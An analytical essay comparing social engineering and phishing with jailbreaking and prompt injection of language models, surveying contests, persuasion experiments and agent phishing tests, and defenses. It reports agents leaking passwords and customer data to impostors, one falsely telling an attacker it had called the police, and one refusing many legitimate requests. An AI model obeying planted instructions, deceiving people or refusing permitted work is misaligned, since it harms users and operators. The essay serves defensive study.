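# Social engineering and phishing as an analogy for jailbreaking language models

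## How people are conned and how language models are attacked

Social engineering, in computer security, means deceiving or persuading people into revealing information or taking an action. For example, a caller might pose as a colleague to get a password, or a scammer might send a fake email from a bank. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have what looks like a similar weakness. A user who finds the right input can get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and a stranger can plant text in a web page that makes a model act against the interests of the person using it. Security writers often compare the two. They argue that language models need several safeguards around them, as employees do, because a company can't remove its employees' willingness to help in the way a software patch removes a known flaw.

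### Telephone pretexts

Some official definitions of social engineering cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The glossary entry *social engineering*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes two such definitions. In testimony to the US Senate in 2000, the American hacker Kevin Mitnick used a wider definition that also included persuading people to act on the intruder's behalf. That definition fits his own record better, since some of his victims typed the commands for him.

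A pretext is the false identity or story that makes a social engineer's request seem legitimate. Attackers commonly pose as new employees, repair people or researchers, according to *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. An attacker can make the pretext more convincing by taking what he learned from one employee and mentioning it to the next, who then has more reason to think he is an insider.

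HOPE's *A History of Social Engineering* (2020), a talk at a hacker conference, traces this kind of deception to the phone phreaks of the 1970s, hobbyists who explored the telephone network and often made free calls on it. Dark Reading's *In Other Words, Lying* recounts how some of them called AT&T operators, pretending to be the company's linemen, and asked for free international connections. Boing Boing's *Legendary psychosubversive hacker Susy Thunder decades later* (2022) retells how Susan Headley, a phreak known as Susy Thunder, took the names of bands' management agencies from record sleeves and called concert venues pretending to work for one of them. Her pretext needed no technical skill, only a name that anyone could find and the venue's staff would recognize. In the late 1970s and early 1980s she worked for a while with Mitnick in Los Angeles.

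### Kevin Mitnick and Motorola

Mitnick, who died in 2023 at 59, got into computers through the phone phreaks. He was first arrested for computer crime at 17, after he walked into a Pacific Bell office and left with computer manuals and the codes to digital door locks, according to the Inquirer's *Pioneering hacker Kevin Mitnick, FBI-wanted felon turned security guru, dead at 59* (2023). He was a fugitive from 1992 until his arrest in North Carolina in February 1995. In March 1999 he pleaded guilty to seven federal counts of wire fraud, computer fraud and interception. His combined sentence of 68 months was then the longest for any computer hacker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kevin Mitnick Sentenced to Nearly Four Years in Prison* (1999). He later became chief hacking officer of KnowBe4, a firm that trains employees to resist the kinds of attacks he once carried out.

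The tools Kevin Mitnick admitted to using included cloned cellular phones and "sniffer" programs, which record what passes over a network, as well as social engineering. Los Angeles prosecutors also brought a state charge against him for illegally accessing computers at California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The encyclopedia article *Kevin Mitnick Case* reports that the district attorney dropped the case because Mitnick had not used a computer. He had phoned the department, called himself a welfare fraud inspector and asked for the records.

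Mitnick left prison in January 2000 and appeared before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs six weeks later. In his written statement, he describes how he reached a particular machine on Motorola's network by deceiving its staff at three levels.

The first obstacle was an access device that required a fixed PIN and a pass code that changed every 60 seconds, so a stolen code would be useless a minute later. Mitnick called the company's Operations Center, and employees there told him the PIN and the current code, so he didn't need to steal the device or break its mathematics. The device still made the attack harder, because he had to call and get someone to agree again each time he wanted to get in, but employees repeatedly agreed.

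At the second level he convinced employees to enable an account for him on one of their machines. At the third he needed the password of an engineer who already had access to one of the computers, and the engineer resisted strongly. Mitnick persuaded the engineer that he was talking to a fellow employee who was looking at a form with the password on it. The engineer had never filled out such a form. The lie presumably worked because he thought he was only telling a colleague something the colleague already had on paper. Mitnick then reached his target from the engineer's machine.

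We have only Mitnick's word for the details, though his guilty plea confirms the outline, including the theft of Motorola's software. Frontline's *the testimony of an ex-hacker* excerpts his spoken answers at the same hearing. In them he said he got the source code for a Motorola phone in 15 to 20 minutes, without planning, while walking home from work in Denver. He did not explain how this fits with the three-level attack, and the two may be separate episodes. He also told the committee that in 20 years he had broken into every system he targeted except one, but nobody knows how many employees refused him before one agreed to help.

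His explanation was that "employees are trained to be helpful, and to do what they are told." A social engineer can exploit the habits that make someone good at their job, so the victim need not be unusually stupid or greedy. Before 1992, Mitnick exploited the same habits at the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration. He learned the agencies' jargon and the name of the relevant system from some employees, then posed to others as a colleague with computer trouble. They used their own legitimate access to run the queries for him, so he got confidential information without touching a computer.

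Mitnick's two statements differ on what had failed. In his spoken remarks he blamed people, "the weakest link in the security chain". In his written statement he blamed verification, meaning the ways an organization checks that someone is who he claims to be. His evidence was a deception of AT&T, which had put passwords on its network access points after an earlier break-in. He got one of the passwords from a manager's secretary. According to Mitnick, the method relied on a voice mailbox that other employees had already set up for him inside the company. Because he had arranged the mailbox that seemed to confirm his identity, a more suspicious secretary might have checked it and been reassured.

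The natural remedy for weak verification is to strengthen it. CISA, for example, advises confirming a doubtful request through contact details already on file. Mitnick recommended risk assessments and audits, but above all training. He argued that policies alone were not enough, because Motorola, Nokia, AT&T and Sun had had them for years and he got in through people who were willing to bypass them. His objection is fair for rules that exist only on paper but weaker for checks that staff cannot skip. He also gave no evidence that trained employees would have turned him away.

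When a senator asked how much hacking relied on manipulating people, Mitnick said that most of his own did, but that most hacking by others exploited flaws in software.

### The origin of phishing

Mitnick's method was slow because each victim required a conversation and often some research. Phishing eliminates most of that work. It is social engineering through messages, often sent in bulk, that falsely appear to come from a trusted source. One of the definitions collected in NIST's *phishing* calls it "a digital form of social engineering".

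The word "phishing" comes from America Online (AOL), an online service of the 1990s. Koceilah Rekouche, a hacker there, took up the practice in 1994, when he was 16. In *Early Phishing*, Rekouche (2011) recalls that a friend had worked out how to pose as AOL staff and get subscribers to hand over their passwords or credit card details. The group mainly wanted to use the service free and anonymously. One of them called the trick "fishing", and Rekouche changed the spelling when he built it into AOHell, a program he gave away. The automated version appeared in January 1995. He claims that it was the first publicly available tool to automate password scams, but not that his group invented them.

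The scheme depended on inexperienced victims. AOL placed new subscribers in special chat rooms for their first few logins, so the attackers could find people who had been online for only minutes. For most of 1995 the company gave its customers little or no warning. It usually closed an attacker's account in less than five minutes, but in that time the automated program could message everyone in perhaps a dozen rooms, some 200 to 300 people. Its user never had to talk to any of them, and the program logged their replies. A built-in help file explained the remaining steps to beginners.

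Rekouche calls the success rate very good but gives no figure. Even if only one person in a hundred replied, a run of 300 messages would have yielded three accounts. People used AOHell in thousands of such attacks during 1995, and by that September there were dozens of similar programs. Closing the attackers' accounts did not stop them, because AOL let people open new ones with false billing details and checked those details only later. Rekouche thinks that an automatic billing check, which much smaller services already had, would have prevented much of the phishing. It would not have required subscribers to be more careful. Phishing later spread to the open internet, and from the early 2000s it was run largely by organized criminals, who could target millions of people at once.

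### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large amount of writing. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better, so that it follows instructions but refuses some, such as requests for help with serious harm. This training curbs harmful answers but may leave the model able to produce them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that attackers try to bring this ability back.

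A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. The human counterpart is a caller who talks a clerk into breaking company policy, roughly as Mitnick did with the Operations Center at Motorola. Both attackers can try one story, see how the target responds and try another. But Mitnick was an impostor who had no right to make the call, whereas a jailbreaker is often an ordinary customer who is allowed to use the model and breaks the rules only by what they request.

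In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator (the business that builds a product on the model). The attacker is often a third party who puts the instructions in a web page or email. The attack works because an application typically combines the instructions it trusts with other text the task requires, and the model receives both through the same channel. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs data as a command.

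In indirect prompt injection, the attacker reaches the model through a document, web page or email that he controls and that the model will read while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's mail when one of the messages contains instructions meant for the model. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see them. This resembles a phishing email that arrives among the messages an employee has to read for work, and that can harm an employer who has never dealt with the sender. AOL's subscribers are a less exact parallel, because they gave away their own passwords rather than somebody else's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also makes the comparison with phishing, and classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

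Attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools, for example by sending email or browsing the web. Software carries out what the model writes and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Someone could plant instructions in any web page or file the agent opens. An agent that follows them takes real actions, whereas a chatbot without tools would only have written a bad answer. The tax agency employees whom Mitnick phoned were in a comparable position, because they had real access and a plausible stranger was telling them how to use it.

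People use the two terms inconsistently. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST also recognizes a direct form of prompt injection, in which the user overrides the operator's instructions, and an attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak if the planted text also gets the model to break its developer's rules. Which defenses make sense depends partly on who is attacking and who stands to lose. For example, OpenAI often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before an important step such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This gives an attentive user the chance to refuse an action prompted by indirect prompt injection, but it does nothing against a jailbreak, because the user asked to confirm is the attacker.

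## Whether models are persuaded the way people are

### How the comparison spread

People were comparing jailbreaks to cons by August 2023, when DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public contest to break chatbots. The contest drew 2,244 people, who exchanged more than 165,000 messages with models from eight companies, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants attacked with words instead of code. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a student who got detailed advice on spying by claiming to be a private investigator, which could also have worked on a person. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, another contestant recalls insisting that he was a historian with a PhD until a model accepted his false version of the First Amendment. A former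 software engineer who competed told CyberScoop that the work was "almost similar to social engineering". Techdirt's *Social Engineering Meets Hacking With Prompt Hacking* made the same comparison but acknowledged that the trick works differently on a human.

Contestants succeeded in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5% of the total, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*. The most successful prompts asked a model to follow a script or play along with a story, while none of the 580 that told it to disregard its instructions worked. But prompts that began by giving the model a role succeeded only 9.8% of the time. Some successes involved no deception, such as getting a model to make up a figure for Florida's economy in the year 2500.

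The security researcher Joseph Thacker made this comparison in an October 2023 essay, *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs*. He found it odd that models fell for tricks that people see through, and thought this was because models lack context, such as how and why someone is using them. He predicted that jailbreaking would get much harder, and might even stop, once models had very long context windows and could take in far more text at once. At the end of the essay he doubted this, because people have a lifetime of context and still get scammed.

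OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Early prompt injections could be bare commands planted in a Wikipedia article, which models often followed. As models got better at ignoring such commands, attackers added cover stories. In OpenAI's example, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, an email posed as a follow-up about staff restructuring, listed some ordinary office tasks, and claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had permission to submit an employee's personal details to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails, including anything about a new-employee process. The user's request therefore made the email appear relevant to the agent's task.

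The email is good evidence that attacks on models now look like cons, but it doesn't show whether models fail for the same reasons people do. Attackers choose their pretexts, so a familiar pretext is mostly evidence about the attacker. In this email, the attacker also addressed the assistant directly about its permissions, which would be strange in a message meant to fool a clerk. To show that the weakness itself is similar, researchers would need to take a request, add something that sways people, change nothing else, and see whether models comply more often. Ideally, they would run the same test on people.

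### The Wharton experiments

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have run the closest thing to such a test. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) used seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the study. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. Every prompt asked for help making a regulated drug or a precursor chemical.

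The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The researchers tested six substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, principle, prompt type and substance, for a total of 126,000. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. The compliance rates include partial answers, which named chemicals but left out details such as quantities.

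Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The table shows the rates for each principle, next to those from an earlier experiment in which the researchers asked an older model to insult the user.

| Principle | How it works on people | Insults, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Drug synthesis, three newer models (2026) |
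|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Commitment | They stay consistent with what they have already agreed to | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Liking | They help those who praise or resemble them | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity | They return favors | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Scarcity | They want what is in short supply or available only briefly | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
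| Social proof | They do what others like them do | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |
| Unity | They favor members of their own group | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |

Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the overall rise in 2026. But the researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the results varied a lot with the wording. They also chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the results don't show how persuasion affects requests that models almost always refuse.

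Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reported that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance, meaning the chance that a model complies divided by the chance that it doesn't. The compliance rate rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, so the odds rose from about 0.55 to about 1.05, a ratio of roughly 1.9. Pooling different models and substances tends to shrink an odds ratio, so an analysis that separated them could give a figure above 2, but the researchers' own account includes only the rates. "Double the odds" is also easy to misread as "twice as likely", when the compliance rate rose by a factor of about 1.45.

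The effect was larger in an earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance with requests for insults or help with drug synthesis from 33.3% to 72.0%. The researchers think reasoning models are more resistant to persuasion, but the two studies can't show how much of the difference came from better models. The older model was also smaller, and half of the comparison involved asking for an insult, which is a much milder request.

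The matched controls make it unlikely that persuasive prompts worked only because they were longer or friendlier, but they don't show why the prompts worked. In the commitment prompts, the model first answered an easier chemistry question. This could raise compliance because the model acts like a person who has said yes once and may want to be consistent. It could also raise compliance because a language model is built to continue text, and an answered chemistry question followed by another one is a pattern to continue. Authority is ambiguous too, since a request from a famous scientist might just look more legitimate.

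The researchers suggest that models learn this behavior from human writing, in which people constantly defer to experts and return favors, and that human raters then reinforce it by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. They call the behavior "parahuman" and say they don't know exactly why it occurs. If they are right, a model could reproduce how people respond to persuasion without having the motives behind it. Some of the triggers listed in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, such as greed, strong emotion and distraction, have no obvious counterpart in a model.

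In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, two of the researchers said that a model was more likely to do something when told that a survey of people favored it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. Newer models complied much less when they detected a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to hide their time pressure in a long list of dull information. They see this resistance as another human trait, since people also resist when they notice that someone is trying to manipulate them. We would also expect it if developers had trained the models against well-known tactics.

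### Agents as victims

The Wharton experiments measured what models wrote. Three other tests from 2026 put models in charge of email or money, so a con could get them to take actions as well as write text.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, gave agents an inbox and let them choose what to do with each message. Reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing counted as detecting a phishing email. Clicking a link, giving out information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as complying. The researchers excluded fake system messages and explicit orders to override instructions, so the emails had to work as ordinary deception. The first six agents safely handled every phishing email from existing public collections. When the researchers used an automated procedure to adapt new emails to each agent's weaknesses, four of the six did much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 still caught every email,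 including those adapted to the other five. The researchers also tried a general-purpose set of attack instructions on nine other agents, four of which detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

The emails that got through tended to pose as a continuation of work already under way. Across 180 trials, this framing had a correlation of 0.24 with missed detection, while authority and urgency had weak negative correlations of −0.15 and −0.20. The researchers then replaced the ongoing-work framing in the general-purpose attack with authority and urgency. GPT-5.4 had detected 25% of the original emails and Gemini 3.5 Flash 67%, but both agents detected every reframed email and complied with none. The rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, so each is probably based on only a dozen or so emails, but the change for GPT-5.4 is large.

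This complicates the Wharton result, in which authority and time pressure made models more compliant. An urgent email from someone important is a well-known sign of phishing, and models' training data presumably includes many descriptions of it. Authority may still work where it is less of a warning sign. Burton (2026) reported in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that agents with a lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations.

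Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes a much smaller test. The security company set up an email agent on the OpenClaw platform, filled its inbox with fake company data and tried four scams. It tested the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and with two sets of instructions. One set covered ordinary office work and the other was explicitly designed to detect phishing, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*.

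Under both sets of instructions, the agent sent passwords and access keys to someone posing as the team lead from an outside Gmail account, and sent a list of 247 customers to someone who claimed to be working from home. It handled the technical attacks better. Under the ordinary instructions it opened a fake gift card page but entered made-up details, and under the stricter ones it refused. It also investigated a malicious app's request for access to a Google account and stopped before granting it. Four scenarios are too few to give a failure rate, but in both complete failures a supposed colleague asked for something plausible, much as Mitnick did with helpful employees. The request for the customer list was routine. The supposed team lead claimed there was a production emergency, and Varonis thinks the agent put solving it ahead of checking who had asked, so urgency can still work on an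 agent.

In November, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested longer cons in *SEA*. They wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in which an attacker messages an agent that can use its owner's payment, shopping, work and other apps. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, who poses as someone the owner trusts and typically asks for a small sum before working up to larger ones. An attack succeeded if the agent moved money or leaked sensitive information. Across 11 models, the success rate in Chinese ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, which the researchers tested on all of them except GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

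The agents rarely checked the attacker's claims. None verified even a third of the suspicious ones, and the average rate in Chinese was about 14.5%. Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where the agent had no way to confirm a story. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the agent's call and vouched for the attacker, much as the voice mailbox Mitnick had arranged at AT&T made him seem legitimate.

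A comparison in this study suggests that what works on people also works on models. The researchers based their tasks on real fraud cases and consulted anti-fraud specialists. Those tasks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a language model. The machine-written attackers asked for implausible sums too early and mentioned things that were not in the owner's records, mistakes that might also have alerted a person.

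Other results look less human. Some agents told the attacker that they had called the police when they had not. The researchers also repeated the attacks with explicit commands mixed into the conversation, which should do little to a human employee except arouse suspicion. In Chinese, the commands raised the success rate against eight of the 11 models, including GPT-5.4, where it rose from 18.1% to 68.8%. Against Claude Opus 4.6 the rate fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the commands exposed the attacker. A model's resistance to a con is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection.

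### Whether models are more gullible than people

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, that people have defenses that models lack. They give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker won't hand over the money, because workers have instincts about risk, know the social norms and have learned the restaurant's procedures. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something seems off. A worker who is unsure can also ask the boss.

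Schneier and Raghavan argue that a model reduces all this context to similarities between pieces of text. Its training also pushes it to please the user and to answer when it should admit doubt. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, peer pressure and false urgency that wouldn't fool a child. They don't claim that people are immune to manipulation. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching employees.

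The low verification rates fit their account well, as does the Varonis agent, which sent the passwords despite instructions to confirm identities. Even the most resistant models did not behave like a worker who checks before deciding. GPT-6 verified only 13.8% of suspicious claims, which He and colleagues take as a sign of general caution. When they tested GPT-5.4 on harmless tasks, it refused 45% of legitimate requests.

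Their examples of childish tricks are less convincing now. None of the 580 blunt override attempts at DEF CON worked, even in 2023. Flattery and other forms of liking raised compliance by only seven points in the 2026 Wharton study, and models sometimes identified the flattery in their written reasoning, which looks at least a little like an interruption reflex. Repetition worked on a model at DEF CON, but it also seems to have become much less effective. Hedrih (2026) reported in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that when researchers kept repeating a false claim to seven models, the models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Claude Sonnet 5's clean record in *AgentPhishing* is also hard to reconcile with a claim about models in general.

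These tests don't show whether models are more gullible than people, because none of them includes results for people facing the same attacks. Tan and colleagues did not test people, and the Wharton researchers used them only to check the grading. Varonis concluded that agents are better than humans at spotting technical tricks and worse at judging social ones, and the summary line of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, describes agents as "as naive as people". Varonis didn't try its phishing attacks on people, so its test supports neither comparison.

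Researchers have compared models with humans on a related weakness, sycophancy. *When the market asks no price* cites Cheng and colleagues, who found leading models 50% more inclined than humans to affirm what a user had done, even when it involved deceiving someone. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's point that models aim to please, although flattering a user is different from obeying an impostor.

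The tests also bear on Thacker's forecast. Context windows have grown enormously since 2023, but jailbreaks and prompt injection persist. The agents that He and colleagues tested could look up contacts, past transactions and messages. The researchers designed these records so that an agent could check every claim the attacker made, but most of the time the agents didn't check. Thacker may have been right that missing context makes models easier to fool, but room for more context doesn't ensure that a model uses it. Schneier and Raghavan add that models can also go wrong when they have too much context.

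OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human can. No current result can refute that forecast, and the evidence on whether greater capability helps is mixed. The Wharton researchers tested the three companies' smaller and cheaper models, so their results may overstate how easily the best ones give in. On the Chinese tasks, however, attackers succeeded almost as often against GPT-6 (27 times out of 160) as against the older GPT-5.4 (29 times). When the attacker added explicit commands, the success rate fell from 68.8% against GPT-5.4 to 42.5% against GPT-6. GPT-5.4 was among the most resistant models in that study but gave away the passwords in Varonis's test, so resisting one kind of con doesn't guarantee resisting another. OpenAI also concedes that using a model intelligent enough to outdo a person won't always be feasible or worth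 the cost.

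## The argument that models cannot be fully patched

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and concludes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Sander Schulhoff, who ran a competition that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts, writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He means that developers can be almost certain a weakness remains after they train a model against an attack, whereas a software bug is almost certainly gone once a programmer fixes it.

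Both remarks fit an argument that runs as follows:

1. Nothing makes people immune to deception.
2. Language models resemble people in this respect.
3. So nothing will make models immune either.
4. So whoever deploys a model should limit what it can do once someone has deceived it.

The advice to limit the damage from successful attacks needs much less support than the prediction that models cannot be fully patched. If one attack in a thousand succeeds against a model today, limiting the damage makes sense whether or not someone builds an immune model in ten years. The prediction matters more to a company deciding whether to wait for a fix.

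### Whether training protects people

UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, ran one of the best tests of the claim about people. It sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed the responses of 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email saw a training page, either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to that email. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

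Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake Outlook password reset got 1.8% of recipients to click, while a supposed change to the vacation policy got 30.8%. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth. The hospital also required an annual security course, but employees who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

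This evidence is about training as employers usually deliver it, and people may be able to learn more than they do from such training. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a phishing link later, though they may already have been more careful.

Other studies disagree about how much training helps. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. But their untrained group had only 462 people, too few to reliably detect a difference as small as the one in San Diego. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months at an organization with more than 1,300 employees, though about 4% of the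 simulated attacks still succeeded in the final quarter. Ho and colleagues warn that such a fall can mean only that the later emails were easier to spot, unless an untrained group received the same ones. Nobody has proved that people can't become immune to phishing, but none of these employers came close to making their staff immune.

### Login keys that work only on the real site

Ho and colleagues suggest that employers would get more for their money from technical measures such as hardware login keys. A good key protects even an employee who has learned nothing from training. Mitnick, by contrast, told the Senate that companies needed training above all.

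A password works for anyone who has it, so an employee who types it into a fake page has given it away. A one-time code is little better, because the fake page can pass it to the real site before it expires. NIST therefore doesn't count typed codes as resistant to phishing. Its standard requires a login method that protects the secret "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

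A site-bound key meets this requirement by using a different secret for each website. Under WebAuthn, a common standard, the site's authenticated domain name determines which secret the key uses. A fake site has a different domain name, however convincing it looks, so the key never produces a response that would work on the real one. Passkeys, which phones and laptops can store, work much the same way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them.

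In July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages that linked to a copy of its login page. The attacker had registered the address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for the company's monitoring to detect it. Cloudflare (2022) reports that three employees entered their passwords, which the page immediately relayed to the attacker. The attacker tried them on the real login page but couldn't get past the physical keys that every employee had to use. A very similar attack compromised another company, Twilio, at around the same time.

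The attacker deceived three people but gained no access. This is the strongest human precedent for limiting what a deceived model can do, but it covers only logins. A key would not have protected the tax agency from the employees who ran searches for Mitnick, because they were already logged in and authorized to use the system.

### One stream of tokens

It is harder to show that models resemble people. Persuasion does make models more compliant, but they also follow planted commands that would only puzzle an employee. The case for limiting models does not depend on the resemblance, though. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C reaches the same advice by comparing models with databases. He is a technical director at the NCSC, which did not include his surname in the post.

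SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. An attacker can then type something that the database reads as part of the command. Programmers can fix this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains. Programmers took a long time to adopt such fixes. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, but is now rare.

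A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the model may follow it, because nothing in the way it processes text marks the CV as data. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the CV as untrusted and training the model to respect the label, but the model still has to interpret the label along with everything else it reads.

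He therefore prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. For example, an email agent can read its user's mailbox, and an email from a stranger might trick it into forwarding private messages that the stranger couldn't otherwise read. Programmers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority a request carries. David C calls a model "inherently confusable" because it can't make that check reliably.

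David C advises limiting the model's powers with ordinary software. One rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to do anything the stranger couldn't. This is safe, but it makes email agents less useful, since people want them to act on messages from outsiders. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

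The fact that models read instructions and data in a single stream explains prompt injection much better than it explains jailbreaks. Even if a model could separate the two perfectly, it would still have to decide which of its user's instructions to refuse.

### "Not solved" and "cannot be solved"

OpenAI's "unlikely" is a forecast, as is David C's statement that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix. Schulhoff is more certain. He argues, among other things, that nobody could test every possible prompt for a model like GPT-5, because the number of them is a one followed by a million zeros. A large text field in a database also accepts more inputs than anyone could test, but a parameterized query handles them all safely because of how it is built. The number of possible prompts matters for models because no one has a comparable guarantee for them.

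Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no such guarantee is possible in the usual design. They want a model's security decisions, such as whether to refuse or to use a tool, to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how someone has encoded it. Let s be the trusted instructions, u and u′ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and D the model's security decisions. The requirement is then:

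D(s, u) = D(s, u′)

Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at its representation inside the model. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the model represents the two kinds of text identically and 1 if their representations never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge would be wrong 1% of the time.

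At the most important step of their proof, Pant and colleagues assume that a model's representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap even in context. Some overlap is certain for single words, because a word such as "the" starts out with the same representation wherever it comes from. But a model could learn to use context to tell the two kinds of text apart. Pant and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a finite amount of training can't certify how a model will treat infinitely many encodings, but a model can behave well without being certified. They exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to an outside program. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the usual design offers no guarantee, which is much weaker than the claim that no solution exists.

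*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several other designs that researchers are working on, including blocks of data that the model can read but not treat as instructions. But separating data from instructions might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by corrupting the details it passes to a tool. If a fake invoice contains a fraudster's account number, an agent could treat the invoice purely as data and still pay the fraudster, as a clerk might.

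The comparison with people adds to the comparison with SQL because parameterized queries stop a visitor's text from running as a command but don't stop the visitor from lying. If someone manages to separate instructions from data inside a model, the remaining attacks will look even more like ordinary fraud.

### Whose problem it is

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. The AI news site argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. Users can learn to avoid scams, but only OpenAI can fix its technology. By comparing the two, the company shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

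The Decoder is right that the flaw is technical, and the complaint about responsibility has some basis. OpenAI's December post ends by advising users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid giving agents broad instructions. But the objection relies too heavily on educating users, given how little training achieved in San Diego. The comparison also doesn't have to shift responsibility to users. In its March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI uses the same comparison to argue for limits in the system around the model, which the company is responsible for building.

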